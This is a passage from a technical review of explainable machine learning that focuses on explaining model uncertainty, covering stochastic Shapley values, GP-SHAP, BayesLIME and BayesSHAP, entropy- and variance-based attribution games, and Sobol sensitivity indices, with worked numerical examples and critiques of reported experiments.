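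Keppens asked the language model GPT-5.4 to calculate and explain likelihood ratios from four small networks, 100 times each. It was usually right, but in a case about traces passing between a victim and a suspect, nearly half the answers were around 390 instead of 18. The model had left out an earlier observation, and in a typical answer it argued incorrectly that the observation made no difference. It also got the jury case wrong four times. When Keppens supplied the exact results and told the model not to recalculate them, all the ratios were correct.

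In the jury case, the model had the correct probabilities but at first did little more than restate them. It often described explaining away once Keppens also supplied the intermediate messages that a standard algorithm passes between variables. Keppens judged the explanations himself and did not test them on users. Still, the study supports using exact software for the calculation and the language model only to put it into words.

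Other researchers use Bayesian networks to make language models easier to explain. Leonelli (2026) argues that explanations produced after the fact have no formal link to the reasoning behind an answer, and proposes a Bayesian network as a transparent layer for the language model. In *ANCHOR* (2026), the language model proposes the factors for an explicit Bayesian calculation. This leaves a record that people can check, but *ANCHOR* warns that the language model may invent some of the structure. The record would then accurately describe a calculation based on false assumptions.

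### From named causes to unnamed weights

A critic of the alarm network can argue that 0.30 is too high a probability for an earthquake to set off the alarm, but a single weight in a neural network can't be disputed this way because it doesn't represent anything people have named. Explanations that use causal stories or step-by-step chains don't carry over directly to neural networks, which have no named variables between the input and the output. A prior over the weights helps even less, since a typical one specifies only that they are probably close to zero.

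Measures that need only a model's inputs and outputs transfer more easily to other models. For example, a researcher can use a value function, as Shapley values do, to measure how much each input changes the log odds of a neural network's prediction.

The problem with the most likely joint state also applies to Bayesian neural networks. Suppose the two binary variables above were a model's parameters, and the model predicted an event exactly when the first one equalled 1. Under the most likely parameters, the event would have probability 0, but averaging over the posterior would give it a probability of 0.6. Explaining a Bayesian neural network using only its most likely parameters can therefore mean explaining a prediction that the full model does not make.

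The Bayesian networks in these examples have fixed probability tables and, despite their name, no posterior over their parameters. The methods therefore explain why a burglary has a probability of 0.58, but not how certain the 0.30 in the table is. Uncertainty about that entry would be epistemic, and the explanation would change with each plausible value of the entry.

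## Uncertainty about an explanation and explanation of an uncertainty

Suppose the owner of the house knows only that an earthquake sets off the alarm with a probability somewhere between 0.10 and 0.50. The alarm's weight as evidence of a burglary could then be anything from 4.5 to 5.8, which is an uncertainty about an explanation. The owner may also want an explanation of an uncertainty, such as why the probability of a burglary after the alarm could be anything from 0.47 to 0.76. That range is so wide because nobody knows how often earthquakes trigger the alarm.

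People easily confuse uncertainty about an explanation with an explanation of uncertainty, because both attach a measure of uncertainty to each feature. But they have different uses. A doctor should not rely on an attribution to blood pressure that could be anything from 0.01 to 0.12. If blood pressure accounts for most of the uncertainty in a patient's risk, however, the doctor might check the reading.

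*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) calls the two tasks "explaining the uncertain" and "explaining the uncertainty", and gives a separate algorithm for each. These names can still be confusing, because the second algorithm follows the tradition of sensitivity analysis and explains how much predictions vary across the data, rather than how unsure a model is about one input.

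### Sources of uncertainty about an explanation

The alarm's weight is uncertain because several models are plausible. Explanations of a Bayesian neural network or an ensemble are uncertain for the same reason, since each sampled network has its own explanation. An explanation of a single fixed model can also be uncertain, either because the explainer relies on random sampling or because another explainer gives a different answer.

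Random sampling can change an explanation a great deal. Software for Shapley values usually fills in missing features from a random sample of training cases, called the background. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same software twice on the same model and the same rejected loan application. The most important features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, the current account and credit history in the other. The model's prediction was the same both times and had high confidence.

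Hwang and colleagues compared this effect with that of retraining the model. On four datasets, they either retrained the model with a different random seed and kept the explainer fixed, or kept the model and changed the explainer's background. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets (392 and 988 cases), while changing the background caused more on the larger ones (about 45,000 cases). That makes sense, since many different models can fit a small dataset. The experiments didn't fully control how the software chose sets of features, so some of the explainer's variation may not come from the background.

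They also tried replacing the random background with cluster centres. Repeated runs then agreed more closely, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on all the training data. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right.

When both the model and the explainer are random, the variance of an attribution splits into two parts, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out:

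total variance = variance between models + average variance between runs on one model

Suppose a feature's attribution averages 2 over many runs on one network and 4 on another, with a variance of 0.5 between runs on each. The total variance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, where the 1 comes from the difference between the networks and the 0.5 from the variation between runs. Averaging over more runs would reduce only the variance between runs.

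Disagreement between explainers doesn't fit this formula, because there is no obvious probability distribution over explainers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. It traces many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the value function or the baseline.

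For example, suppose two features always have equal values and a model uses only the first. If a value function fills in a missing feature independently of the known one, the first feature gets all the credit. If it instead fills in the missing feature with the known one's value, each gets half. Both calculations are exact, so more data or sampling would not settle the disagreement, and the user has to decide which question to ask.

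### Why the two answers differ

Chau and colleagues prove that the two notions generally differ for Shapley values. If a model is random, the value of each set of features is random too, and so are the Shapley values, which are then called stochastic Shapley values. Their averages are the Shapley values of the average model, but their variances are generally not the Shapley values of the variance.

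The two-weight model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why. Suppose both inputs equal 1, so that f = w₁ + w₂, and the posterior variances of w₁ and w₂ are 1 and 4, with a covariance of −1. The negative covariance means if one weight is higher than expected, the other is probably lower. This is common when two features tend to rise together in the training data, because the data then determine the sum of the weights better than either weight alone.

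If a missing feature counts as zero, the first feature adds w₁ to the prediction and the second adds w₂, regardless of the order in which they are added. The attributions are therefore w₁ and w₂, with variances of 1 and 4.

Explaining the uncertainty requires defining the value of a set of features as the variance of the prediction that uses only those features. This variance is 0 for no features, 1 for the first alone, 4 for the second alone, and 1 + 4 + 2 × (−1) = 3 for both. The first feature adds 1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second (3 − 4), so its Shapley value is 0. The second adds 4 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second (3 − 1), so its Shapley value is 3.

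| | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the attribution | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of the prediction's variance | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The attribution to the first feature is uncertain, yet the feature gets no share of the prediction's uncertainty, because the variance of its weight and the negative covariance with the second weight cancel out. With a covariance of −1.5, its share would be −0.5. A variance can't be negative, so these shares can't serve as error bars.

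If the covariance is zero, the variance of the full prediction is 5 and the features' shares of it are 1 and 4, the same as the variances of their attributions. This agreement also depends on the features not interacting. Suppose the model adds a third, independent weight when both features are present. Each attribution then includes half of this weight, so its variance rises by a quarter of the weight's variance, but each feature's share of the prediction's variance rises by half of the weight's variance.

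Some methods make the uncertainty about an explanation and the explanation of the uncertainty agree by assumption. *Variational Shapley Network* (Ketenci, Urteaga and colleagues, 2024) trains a network that outputs a mean and a variance for each feature's attribution. It models the attributions as independent, so the variances, plus a constant for noise, add up to the variance of the prediction. This makes the output easy to read, but the network cannot represent weights that offset each other. Its variances also describe noise in the data rather than uncertainty about the network's weights. In the paper's example, blue pixels suggest a dolphin because they often show water, but they may also show sky.

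### Stochastic Shapley values for Gaussian processes

GP-SHAP, the method of Chau and colleagues, starts from the posterior of a Gaussian process, which gives a mean for the function at every input and a covariance for every pair of inputs.

The payoff of a feature set S is the function's average over cases that share this input's values for the features in S. This average is random because the function is random. GP-SHAP estimates it as a weighted sum of the function's values at the training points, with more weight on points that resemble the input in the features in S. The function's values are jointly normal, so the payoffs of all the sets are too.

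Shapley values are fixed weighted sums of the payoffs. If v is the list of payoffs and A is the matrix of Shapley weights, the attributions φ follow the distribution

φ ~ N(A E[v], A Var[v] Aᵀ)

where E[v] contains the mean payoffs and Var[v] their variances and covariances. For every function in the posterior, the attributions still add up exactly to the difference between that function's prediction and its average.

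In the two-weight example, the covariance matrix of the attributions has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 4). Its diagonal entries, 1 and 4, are the variances of the attributions, and its row sums, 0 and 3, are the shares of the prediction's variance. Methods that attribute uncertainty through covariances can therefore link uncertainty about an explanation to the explanation of an uncertainty. A chart with separate error bars shows only the variances, so it omits the covariance that a reader would need to work out the shares.

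Chau and colleagues applied an extended version of the method to data on 569 patients with breast tumours. For one patient, the measurements "worst fractal dimension" and "worst perimeter" had average attributions of similar size, but the attribution for the first was much more uncertain. A doctor who saw only the averages would trust both attributions equally.

Chau and colleagues also ranked the features over many patients in two ways. The first ranking used the absolute value of each patient's average attribution. The second averaged the absolute value over the whole distribution, and placed worst fractal dimension above a feature that had outranked it in the first. They present this as an advantage because it takes the uncertainty into account. But it can also mislead, since an attribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has an average absolute value of about 0.8. A feature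 may therefore rank highly only because the model has learned little about it.

Computing GP-SHAP exactly requires a payoff for every set of features. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid this for a type of Gaussian process that is a sum of separate functions, one for each set of features. They define the value of a set as the sum of the functions that use only its features, and can then calculate the means and variances of the attributions in time that grows with the square of the number of features. However, their value function differs from GP-SHAP's, so the two methods may give different attributions for the same model.

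Stochastic Shapley values describe uncertainty about the function, whereas distributional values attribute a change in the whole predictive distribution. The idea also works for other probabilistic models, but the formulas for the normal distribution do not apply to Bayesian neural networks.

### Explanation distributions for Bayesian neural networks

For neural networks, researchers usually have to sample the explanation distribution. When Bykov and colleagues explain an image, each sampled network produces a heatmap with a relevance score for every pixel.

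They summarise the heatmaps with pixel-wise percentiles. The 5th percentile, which they call the Intersection, is clearly positive only where about 95% of the networks find evidence for the predicted class. The 95th percentile, or Union, also includes pixels that only a small minority of the networks rely on.

Bykov and colleagues tested these summaries on images of handwritten digits placed over unrelated photographs, where a good explanation should highlight the digit. With an ensemble of 100 networks, the results were as follows:

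| Summary | Share of positive relevance on the digit | Probability that a digit pixel scores above a background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 95th percentile | 0.77 | 0.88 |

They conclude that the low percentile is precise but incomplete, while the high percentile covers more of the object. The middle column supports this, but the last column is harder to interpret because a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 0.16 is much worse. The scores are probably this low because relevance varies more on the digit than on the background, so a low percentile makes many digit pixels negative and a high percentile makes them positive. If so, the 0.88 partly measures how much the networks disagree. The precision of the low percentile also depended on the posterior. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one trained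 set of weights, 0.78 of the low percentile's positive relevance was on the digit, compared with 0.85 for the average explanation.

In a second test, a network classified lung tissue images as cancerous or not, and pathologists had marked the cancer cells. The probability that a marked pixel scored above an unmarked one rose steadily from 0.60 for the 1st percentile to 0.72 for the 99th, compared with 0.66 for the average. Bykov and colleagues suggest high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is the main danger, and low percentiles for finding the most likely tumour sites. In their first version, they predicted that this would speed up diagnosis, which the localisation scores do not show. In the version published in 2025, they claim only that the framework "may support the visualization of explanation stability".

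Low percentiles can also show whether a suspicious pattern is specific to one network. In a well-known photo dataset, many horse pictures carry a watermark, which networks learn to use as a clue. The watermark remained highly relevant at the 5th percentile, so nearly all the sampled networks relied on it.

Chen and colleagues compared more summaries of several networks' explanations, using simulated faults in electrical power signals. They knew exactly when each fault occurred and measured how well the most relevant time points overlapped with it. For the seven fault types on which the methods differed, overlap rose from 0.257 with one network to 0.299 with the average explanation of five networks. The average also gave higher overlap than every percentile, and the variance of the explanations gave the lowest.

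Averaging explanations does not always help. The ensemble did better on five of the seven fault types and worse on the other two. With Monte Carlo dropout and a Laplace approximation, the average explanation was no better than that of a single network. Adding strong noise to the signals also changed the ensemble's average explanation almost completely, with a correlation of 0.11 between the explanations before and after.

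A larger sample would not fix all of these problems. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an average explanation, with separate terms for the finite sample and the approximate posterior. Sampling more networks reduces only the first term. If dropout approximates the posterior badly, the explanation distribution will be wrong however many networks a researcher explains.

### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

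BayesLIME and BayesSHAP also return an interval for each attribution, but they treat the model as fixed. LIME fits its linear model to the outputs for many small random changes to the input, called perturbations, so the result depends on which ones it happens to draw. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turned this fit into a Bayesian regression:

f(z) = φ·z + error

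Here z is a perturbed input, f(z) is the model's output, and φ contains the attributions. The error has a smaller variance for perturbations close to the original input, so they get more weight in the regression. BayesSHAP uses the same regression, but with the weights that yield Shapley values.

The regression gives a posterior for φ, whose mean is the ordinary LIME or SHAP explanation. It also estimates how badly a linear model fits. With more perturbations, the uncertainty about φ shrinks towards zero, but the misfit remains if the explained model is nonlinear near the input. The intervals for φ can therefore be very narrow even when the explanation describes the model poorly.

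Slack and colleagues computed the 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and checked whether they contained the attributions computed from 10,000. Depending on the dataset, the intervals contained them 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% of the time for BayesSHAP. The intervals therefore predict fairly well what the same explainer would return with far more perturbations, but this test doesn't measure whether the attributions describe the model correctly.

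The regression also predicts how many perturbations, N, an interval of a given width will need:

N = 4s²c² / (πW²)

W is the desired width, s² is the weighted squared error of the linear fit, π is the average closeness weight of the perturbations, and c is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Halving the width takes four times as many perturbations. For images of the digit 4, the number needed ranged from 200 to 20,000, so any fixed number would be too small for some images and more than necessary for others.

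In a small study, 31 students and researchers tried to recognise digits after the software had hidden the parts that an explanation marked as important. They made errors on 30.7% of the images with explanations from BayesLIME and 25.7% with those from LIME. Slack and colleagues infer that BayesLIME found more informative parts. But the test measures which parts matter to people, and a network may rely on different parts.

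Chau and colleagues applied BayesSHAP and GP-SHAP to a model of Californian house prices. The BayesSHAP intervals were about equally wide for every feature, because they reflect the overall quality of the estimate. The GP-SHAP intervals differed between features, because the training data determined the effects of some features more precisely than those of others. More data and more sets of features generally narrowed the intervals, and the uncertainty from estimation fell faster. A combined method, BayesGP-SHAP, adds the two variances, but users cannot tell from its single interval whether they need more computation or more data.

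### Choosing perturbations

Each perturbation requires another run of the model, so it helps to choose informative ones. Slack and colleagues proposed choosing those for which the current explanation's predictions of the model's output are most uncertain. On images of French bulldogs, explanations stabilised after a few hundred model runs with this approach, compared with more than 1,000 with random perturbations.

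The most uncertain perturbations are often far from the original input, where the model's behaviour says little about the case at hand. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, address this with a method called EAGLE. It chooses the perturbation z with the largest value of

closeness(z) × zᵀVz

where V describes the remaining uncertainty about the attributions. They prove that this choice gives the largest expected reduction in that uncertainty at each step.

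EAGLE needed 310 to 390 runs of the model to reach the certainty that BayesLIME reached with 500. Its five most important features were also more consistent between repeated explanations than BayesLIME's on all six datasets, and the most consistent of all the methods on four of them. On a criminal justice dataset, the overlap between repeated lists of features was 0.80 for EAGLE and 0.77 for both BayesLIME and plain LIME.

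The extra consistency takes time. On that dataset, 500 runs took EAGLE 8.2 seconds and BayesLIME 14.6, but LIME only 0.11. A user with a fast model could give LIME about 70 times as many perturbations in the time EAGLE needs, which might improve consistency more. EAGLE makes more sense when each run of the model is slow or expensive.

Its guarantee of accuracy also assumes that the model is linear near the input, apart from random noise. But an ordinary trained model always returns the same output for the same input, so any deviation from linearity is systematic, and more perturbations won't average it away.

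### Whether an average explanation describes any model

Suppose half of the networks in a posterior rely entirely on feature A and the other half entirely on feature B. The average explanation gives each feature half the credit, yet no network uses both. Bykov and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem. They sampled many networks and explained how each one classified the same picture of trousers. The heatmaps fell into seven clusters with visibly different patterns.

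The average explanation is still correct as an explanation of the average prediction, which does depend on both features. This holds for Shapley values with a fixed value function and for plain gradients, but not for every method. If two networks respond to a feature with slopes of 2 and −2, their average gradient is correctly 0. But many heatmaps show only the size of the gradient, which averages 2, so the map would highlight a feature that has no effect on the average prediction. Chen and colleagues note that average explanations from LIME and some other common methods also generally differ from the explanation of the average prediction.

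For a Gaussian process, the average attribution is at least a plausible explanation, because the attributions are jointly normal, so the average is also the most likely value. This may not hold for neural networks, because their posteriors can contain several distinct groups of solutions.

Percentiles do not solve the problem, because they treat each feature separately. In the example with features A and B, both features have full importance at the 95th percentile and none at the 5th, which doesn't show that each network relies on exactly one of them. Clustering the explanations would reveal the two groups and their sizes, but it requires many sampled networks, and the five in a typical deep ensemble are too few.

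## Choosing which measure of uncertainty to explain

The two-weight example above used the variance of the prediction as the measure of uncertainty, but a method could also explain the prediction's entropy, the width of an interval or the model's error. These choices can give different answers, sometimes with opposite signs, so "explain the uncertainty" is ambiguous until someone chooses a value function.

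### One feature for the mean, another for the spread

In the earlier example from Watson and colleagues, the features X and Z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome Y is normal with mean X and standard deviation Z. The standard Shapley value of Z is zero.

Now suppose the target is entropy. A normal distribution with standard deviation z has an entropy of ln z + 1.42 nats, whatever its mean. Entropy can be negative for a continuous outcome, and only differences matter. The average of ln z between 0 and 1 is −1, so the average entropy over all cases is 0.42. Define the value of a set of known features as the average entropy over all cases that match on those features. Whichever feature is learned first, learning Z changes this value from 0.42 to ln z + 1.42, and learning X doesn't change it. Z therefore receives an attribution of ln z + 1, and X receives 0.

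At z = 0.1, Z's attribution is −1.30 nats, so Z makes this prediction more certain than the average one. At z = 0.9, the attribution is +0.89 nats. The sign changes at about z = 0.37.

### Four value functions from information theory

Averaged entropy is one of several value functions, or "games", that Watson and colleagues study. Write p_x for the model's full prediction, p_S for the prediction based only on the features in S, and p_0 for the prediction with no features at all. One of the games also needs the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a distribution q stands in for a distribution p:

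D(p, q) = Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / q(y) ]

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For a continuous outcome, an integral replaces the sum.

| Game | Value of the set S | Attributions sum to | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | −D(p_x, p_S) | D(p_x, p_0) | How did each feature help turn the prediction made without features into this one? |
| Information gain | −H(p_S) | H(p_0) − H(p_x) | How much uncertainty did each feature remove, compared with knowing nothing? |
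| Conditional entropy | H(p_S) | H(p_x) − H(p_0) | How much uncertainty did each feature add, compared with knowing nothing? |
| Averaged entropy | average of H(p_x) over cases that share the features in S | H(p_x) − its average over all cases | Why is this prediction more or less uncertain than usual? |

The Kullback-Leibler game comes from earlier work by Jethani and colleagues. It counts any change in the prediction, including a shift in the mean, so it doesn't isolate uncertainty. Its attributions never sum to less than zero. With x = 0.5 in the example, they sum to 1.24 nats at z = 0.1 and to 0.13 nats at z = 0.9.

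Information gain and conditional entropy are the same game with the sign reversed. The information gain for a single case can be negative. Suppose a disease has probability 0.75 among the 80% of patients who test positive and 0.5 among the rest. Before the test, its probability is 0.7, with an entropy of 0.611 nats. A negative result raises the entropy to 0.693 nats, so it gives the doctor information but leaves her less certain. Averaged over all patients, the test still reduces uncertainty.

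X receives a nonzero attribution under conditional entropy but not under averaged entropy. When Z is known and X is not, the mean of the normal distribution is uncertain, so the prediction must cover every possible mean as well as the noise. Learning X removes that extra spread. Averaged entropy excludes the extra spread because it averages the entropies of complete cases, in which X is already known.

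| Game and case | X | Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional entropy, z = 0.1 | −0.63 | −1.21 | −1.84 |
| Averaged entropy, z = 0.1 | 0 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| Conditional entropy, z = 0.9 | −0.12 | +0.48 | +0.36 |
| Averaged entropy, z = 0.9 | 0 | +0.89 | +0.89 |

X matters more at z = 0.1 than at z = 0.9 because there is little noise at z = 0.1, so most of the uncertainty that remains once Z is known is about the mean. Learning X removes 1.06 nats at z = 0.1, compared with 0.05 at z = 0.9.

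Both sets of attributions are correct. Conditional entropy suits someone deciding which features to collect, since X does make the outcome easier to predict. Averaged entropy suits someone who has a complete record and wants to know why the model is unusually unsure about it.

Averaged entropy is more practical than conditional entropy. An ordinary trained model accepts only complete inputs, so conditional entropy would require a new model, or an estimate of the missing distribution, for every set of features. Partly for this reason, Watson and colleagues use averaged entropy in all their experiments. Koenen and colleagues also use it when they extend the approach to several outputs at once.

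Watson and colleagues write v_H for conditional entropy and v_H* for averaged entropy, whereas Koenen and colleagues write v_H for averaged entropy. A reader who assumed v_H meant the same thing in both papers would expect X to receive a share when it receives none.

### Tests of the averaged-entropy game

To check that the method can separate the mean from the spread, Watson and colleagues adapted a benchmark by Jerome Friedman. Features 1 to 5 determine the outcome's spread, and features 6 to 10 determine its mean. They trained one model on 2,000 cases to predict the mean and a second to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared errors, then computed Shapley values for both. The table shows the range containing the middle 90% of the Shapley values, averaged over 50 repetitions.

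| Feature | True role | Attributions for the mean | Attributions for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | spread | −0.07 to 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.30 |
| 4 | spread | −0.09 to 0.10 | −0.48 to 1.03 |
| 8 | mean | −1.28 to 2.29 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| 9 | mean | −4.59 to 4.13 | −0.05 to 0.13 |

The widths of the ranges clearly separate the five features that affect the spread from the five that don't. Feature 3 has the narrowest range in the first group, and feature 9 has the widest in the second. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two groups, but its table matches the design.) The ranges have a conformal guarantee of containing at least 90% of new attributions on average, and in the test they contained between 89.5% and 90.4%. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the attributions are right, and a narrow range around zero doesn't prove that a feature is useless.

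A second experiment looked at features whose distribution changes after training, as when a hospital replaces a measuring device. Watson and colleagues used four medical and signal-processing datasets, training a classifier on 80% of the cases and adding a little random noise to one feature in the rest. The altered feature received unusually large attributions, positive or negative, although its values rarely fell outside the range seen in training. The researchers present these results in charts and don't report how often the method detects a change. They also altered only one feature at a time, whereas several related features may shift together in real data.

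In the third experiment, Watson and colleagues used the Friedman benchmark again, with 5,000 training cases, and deleted up to half of the feature values at random. They wanted to rank the features that affect the spread above those that don't, so that someone with a limited budget would know which missing values to collect first. With half the values deleted, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.682. This is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, and guessing would give 0.5. The method therefore ranked nearly a third of these pairs in the wrong order at this level of missing data, although the paper says it "reliably" ranks important features higher.

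In all of these tests, the researchers decided where the uncertainty in the data came from. The tests are therefore fair checks of the calculation but weak evidence about real cases, where uncertainty can have many sources.

### Total, aleatoric or epistemic

With an ensemble, the same Shapley calculation can explain the total entropy, its aleatoric part or its epistemic part. Watson and colleagues leave this choice to the user. In one demonstration, they trained networks to tell apart pairs of similar handwritten digits and measured uncertainty with 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. The upper loop of a 9 reduced the epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle and small lower loop of an 8 increased it. The attributions for aleatoric uncertainty were scattered across the image.

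With only two classes, explaining the total entropy may add little to an ordinary explanation of the prediction. A single probability determines both the prediction and its entropy, so anything that moves the probability towards 0.5 also raises the entropy. Watson and colleagues found that the two kinds of explanation were closely related for pairs of digits, and less closely related for all ten digits. The two separate cleanly in the X and Z example only because the outcome's mean and spread can vary independently.

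The best measure to explain depends on how the uncertainty estimate will be used. Hofman and colleagues use total uncertainty when a model may decline to answer cases it is likely to get wrong, and epistemic uncertainty when it must recognise inputs unlike its training data. When a measure triggers a warning, the explanation should address that measure.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to choose what kind of explanation to give. If epistemic uncertainty is high, they withhold the explanation, because the model had too little data near the input for its reasoning to be meaningful. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, they offer a counterfactual, which is a similar case with a different label. Such a case is usually close by because the classes overlap in these regions, whereas feature attributions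 there tend to change when the input changes slightly. If both uncertainties are low, they offer attributions. Their experiments support these choices based on how near the counterfactuals are and how stable the attributions are, but don't test whether users understand the explanations.

### Variance, interval width and loss

Variance and interval width can replace entropy in the averaged game. For the X and Z example, X again receives nothing and Z receives the following:

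| Target | z = 0.1 | z = 0.45 | z = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | −0.32 | −0.13 | +0.48 |
| Width of the central 90% interval | −1.32 | −0.16 | +1.32 |
| Entropy (nats) | −1.30 | +0.20 | +0.89 |

The three measures rank any two cases in the same order, but at z = 0.45 they differ on whether Z raises or lowers the uncertainty, because each uses a different average as its baseline. Entropy depends on the logarithm of z, so a few very precise predictions pull its average down. Variance depends on the square of z, so the noisiest predictions pull its average up. For the same reason, of the two extremes, the case at z = 0.1 is farther from the average entropy, while the case at z = 0.9 is farther from the average variance. A user who sees only "this feature increased the uncertainty" could draw the wrong conclusion.

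Some measures also depend on the units of the outcome. If a hospital records length of stay in hours instead of days, attributions to interval width grow by a factor of 24 and attributions to variance by a factor of 576, but attributions to entropy stay the same. But entropy does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. An even chance of staying 1 or 2 days has the same entropy as an even chance of staying 1 or 30 days. A hospital planning its beds should therefore prefer variance or width, while entropy makes more sense for diagnoses, which have no natural distance between them.

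"Variance" can also mean how sensitive a prediction is to its inputs, rather than how uncertain the outcome is. A model can be very sensitive to a feature while being certain about the outcome, or the reverse. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) explains this sensitivity by varying the unknown features slightly around the input and measuring how much the model's output changes. Fixing an influential feature reduces this variation, so its attribution is negative, and the attributions sum to minus the initial variance. If the model outputs X, the mean in the example, X receives all the credit and Z none.

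Gajewski and colleagues argue that variance is the only suitable choice. They start from the reasonable requirement that adding a constant to every output should not affect the attributions. They infer that the value function must be the average of some function of the output's deviation from its mean, and then add further conditions that leave only the square. This inference does not follow, because entropy and interval width are also unaffected by an added constant and neither has that form. A stronger argument for variance is that the contributions of independent features add up.

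*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) explains the width of conformal intervals. The method trains a separate model on each set of features, calibrates it, and uses the width of its interval as the set's value. The simplest conformal method for regression puts the same margin around every prediction, so all cases would get the same explanation. A useful explanation of one case requires a method that adapts the width to the case, either by scaling the margin with an estimate of the local noise or by predicting the ends of the interval directly.

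In Il Idrissi and colleagues' version of the Friedman benchmark, the attributions to interval width fell between the attributions to the mean and those to the variance. They take this to mean that intervals capture more than means and variances do. Retraining is another likely reason. A model that lacks a feature needed to predict the mean makes larger errors, so its intervals must be wider, and the feature receives credit just as X did under conditional entropy.

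They also explain the two ends of the interval separately. Someone assessing flood risk may care only about how high the river could rise, which makes the upper end more useful than the width. However, a feature can raise the upper end by raising the expected level, increasing the uncertainty, or both, and the attribution alone doesn't show which.

Loss is the measure furthest from uncertainty, because it compares a prediction with what happened. *LossSHAP*, an earlier method, attributes the error on one case to its features. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) similarly defines the value of a set of inputs as how much the set reduces loss compared with using no inputs. With the best possible predictors, adding an input never reduces this value on average, but it may for a single case.

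Luck also affects the loss. Suppose the model predicts a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Its logarithmic loss, −ln p(y), is 0.81 if the outcome is 0.5 and 2.81 if it is 2.3, although the model's uncertainty is the same in both cases. The games above remove the luck by averaging over possible outcomes. The Kullback-Leibler game averages the loss over the full prediction, and information gain averages it over the prediction from the known features.

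Loss also requires the true answer. Watson and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where someone may see an advertisement today and buy the product a week later. An explanation of entropy is available immediately and could help find a faulty feature during that week. When labels exist, loss can reveal that a model is confidently wrong, which no measure computed from the model's predictions alone can do.

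### Variance across a whole population

Engineers asked a related question long before machine learning researchers did. Global sensitivity analysis takes a model with uncertain inputs, such as a river simulation, and divides the variance of its output among those inputs. The result describes how much each input contributes across the whole range of plausible inputs, rather than in a single case.

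The usual measures are Sobol indices. The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that it explains by itself:

S_j = Var(E[f | x_j]) / Var(f)

An input's total index is the share of the output variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. It includes every interaction involving that input. If a model computes x₁ + x₁x₂ from two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, half of the output variance comes from x₁ alone and half from the interaction.

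| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shapley effect | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Total index | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Shapley effects are Shapley values that use the explained variance, Var(E[f | x_S]), as the value of a set of inputs. They divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so with independent inputs they always lie between the first-order and total Sobol indices, as *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) shows. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) lists practical questions that such indices can help answer. One is which input to measure more precisely to reduce the output's variance the most, which calls for the first-order index. Another is which inputs one can fix without affecting the output, which calls for the total index.

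Correlated inputs make Sobol indices hard to interpret, because they no longer divide the variance into separate shares. Shapley effects still cannot be negative and sum to one, but they can be positive for an input that the model never uses. If the output is x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of ρ with x₁, the Shapley effect of x₂ is ρ²/2, which is 0.32 for a correlation of 0.8. This value is sensible as a measure of how informative x₂ is about the output, but misleading as a description of what the model computes. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that limitations of Shapley effects have led researchers to develop newer indices. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes one of them.

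These methods can miss Z as completely as standard Shapley values do. In the X and Z example, the variance of Y is 5/12, of which X explains 1/12 (20%) and noise accounts for the rest. Z has a first-order index of zero because the expected outcome is 0.5 whatever the value of Z. Iooss, Ribatet and Marrel (2008), in *Global sensitivity analysis of stochastic computer models with joint metamodels*, handle simulations with this kind of noise by fitting one model to the mean and another to the spread. A sensitivity analysis of the second model would detect Z's effect.

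### Objections to the Shapley approach

There is no neutral way to remove a feature from a model. As the earlier example of two equal features showed, the credit each feature gets depends on whether the missing values are filled in independently of the known ones. A third option is to fill them in using knowledge of cause and effect. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this problem too, and they leave the choice to the user.

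The problem is arguably worse for epistemic uncertainty than for predictions. Drawing features independently can create impossible cases, such as a two-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms. A good model should have high epistemic uncertainty about such a case because nothing like it appeared in training. If many of the artificial cases are like this, the average uncertainty will be too high, and an ordinary patient's features will seem to make the model's uncertainty unusually low.

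Watson and colleagues tested several ways to fill in missing values on simulated data with four correlated features, for which they could calculate the correct attributions. No method was always best. Most became more accurate with more data, and those that accounted for the correlations generally did better when the correlations were strong. Explaining the spread is also harder than explaining a prediction, because it requires estimating the spread from the errors of a model that is itself an estimate.

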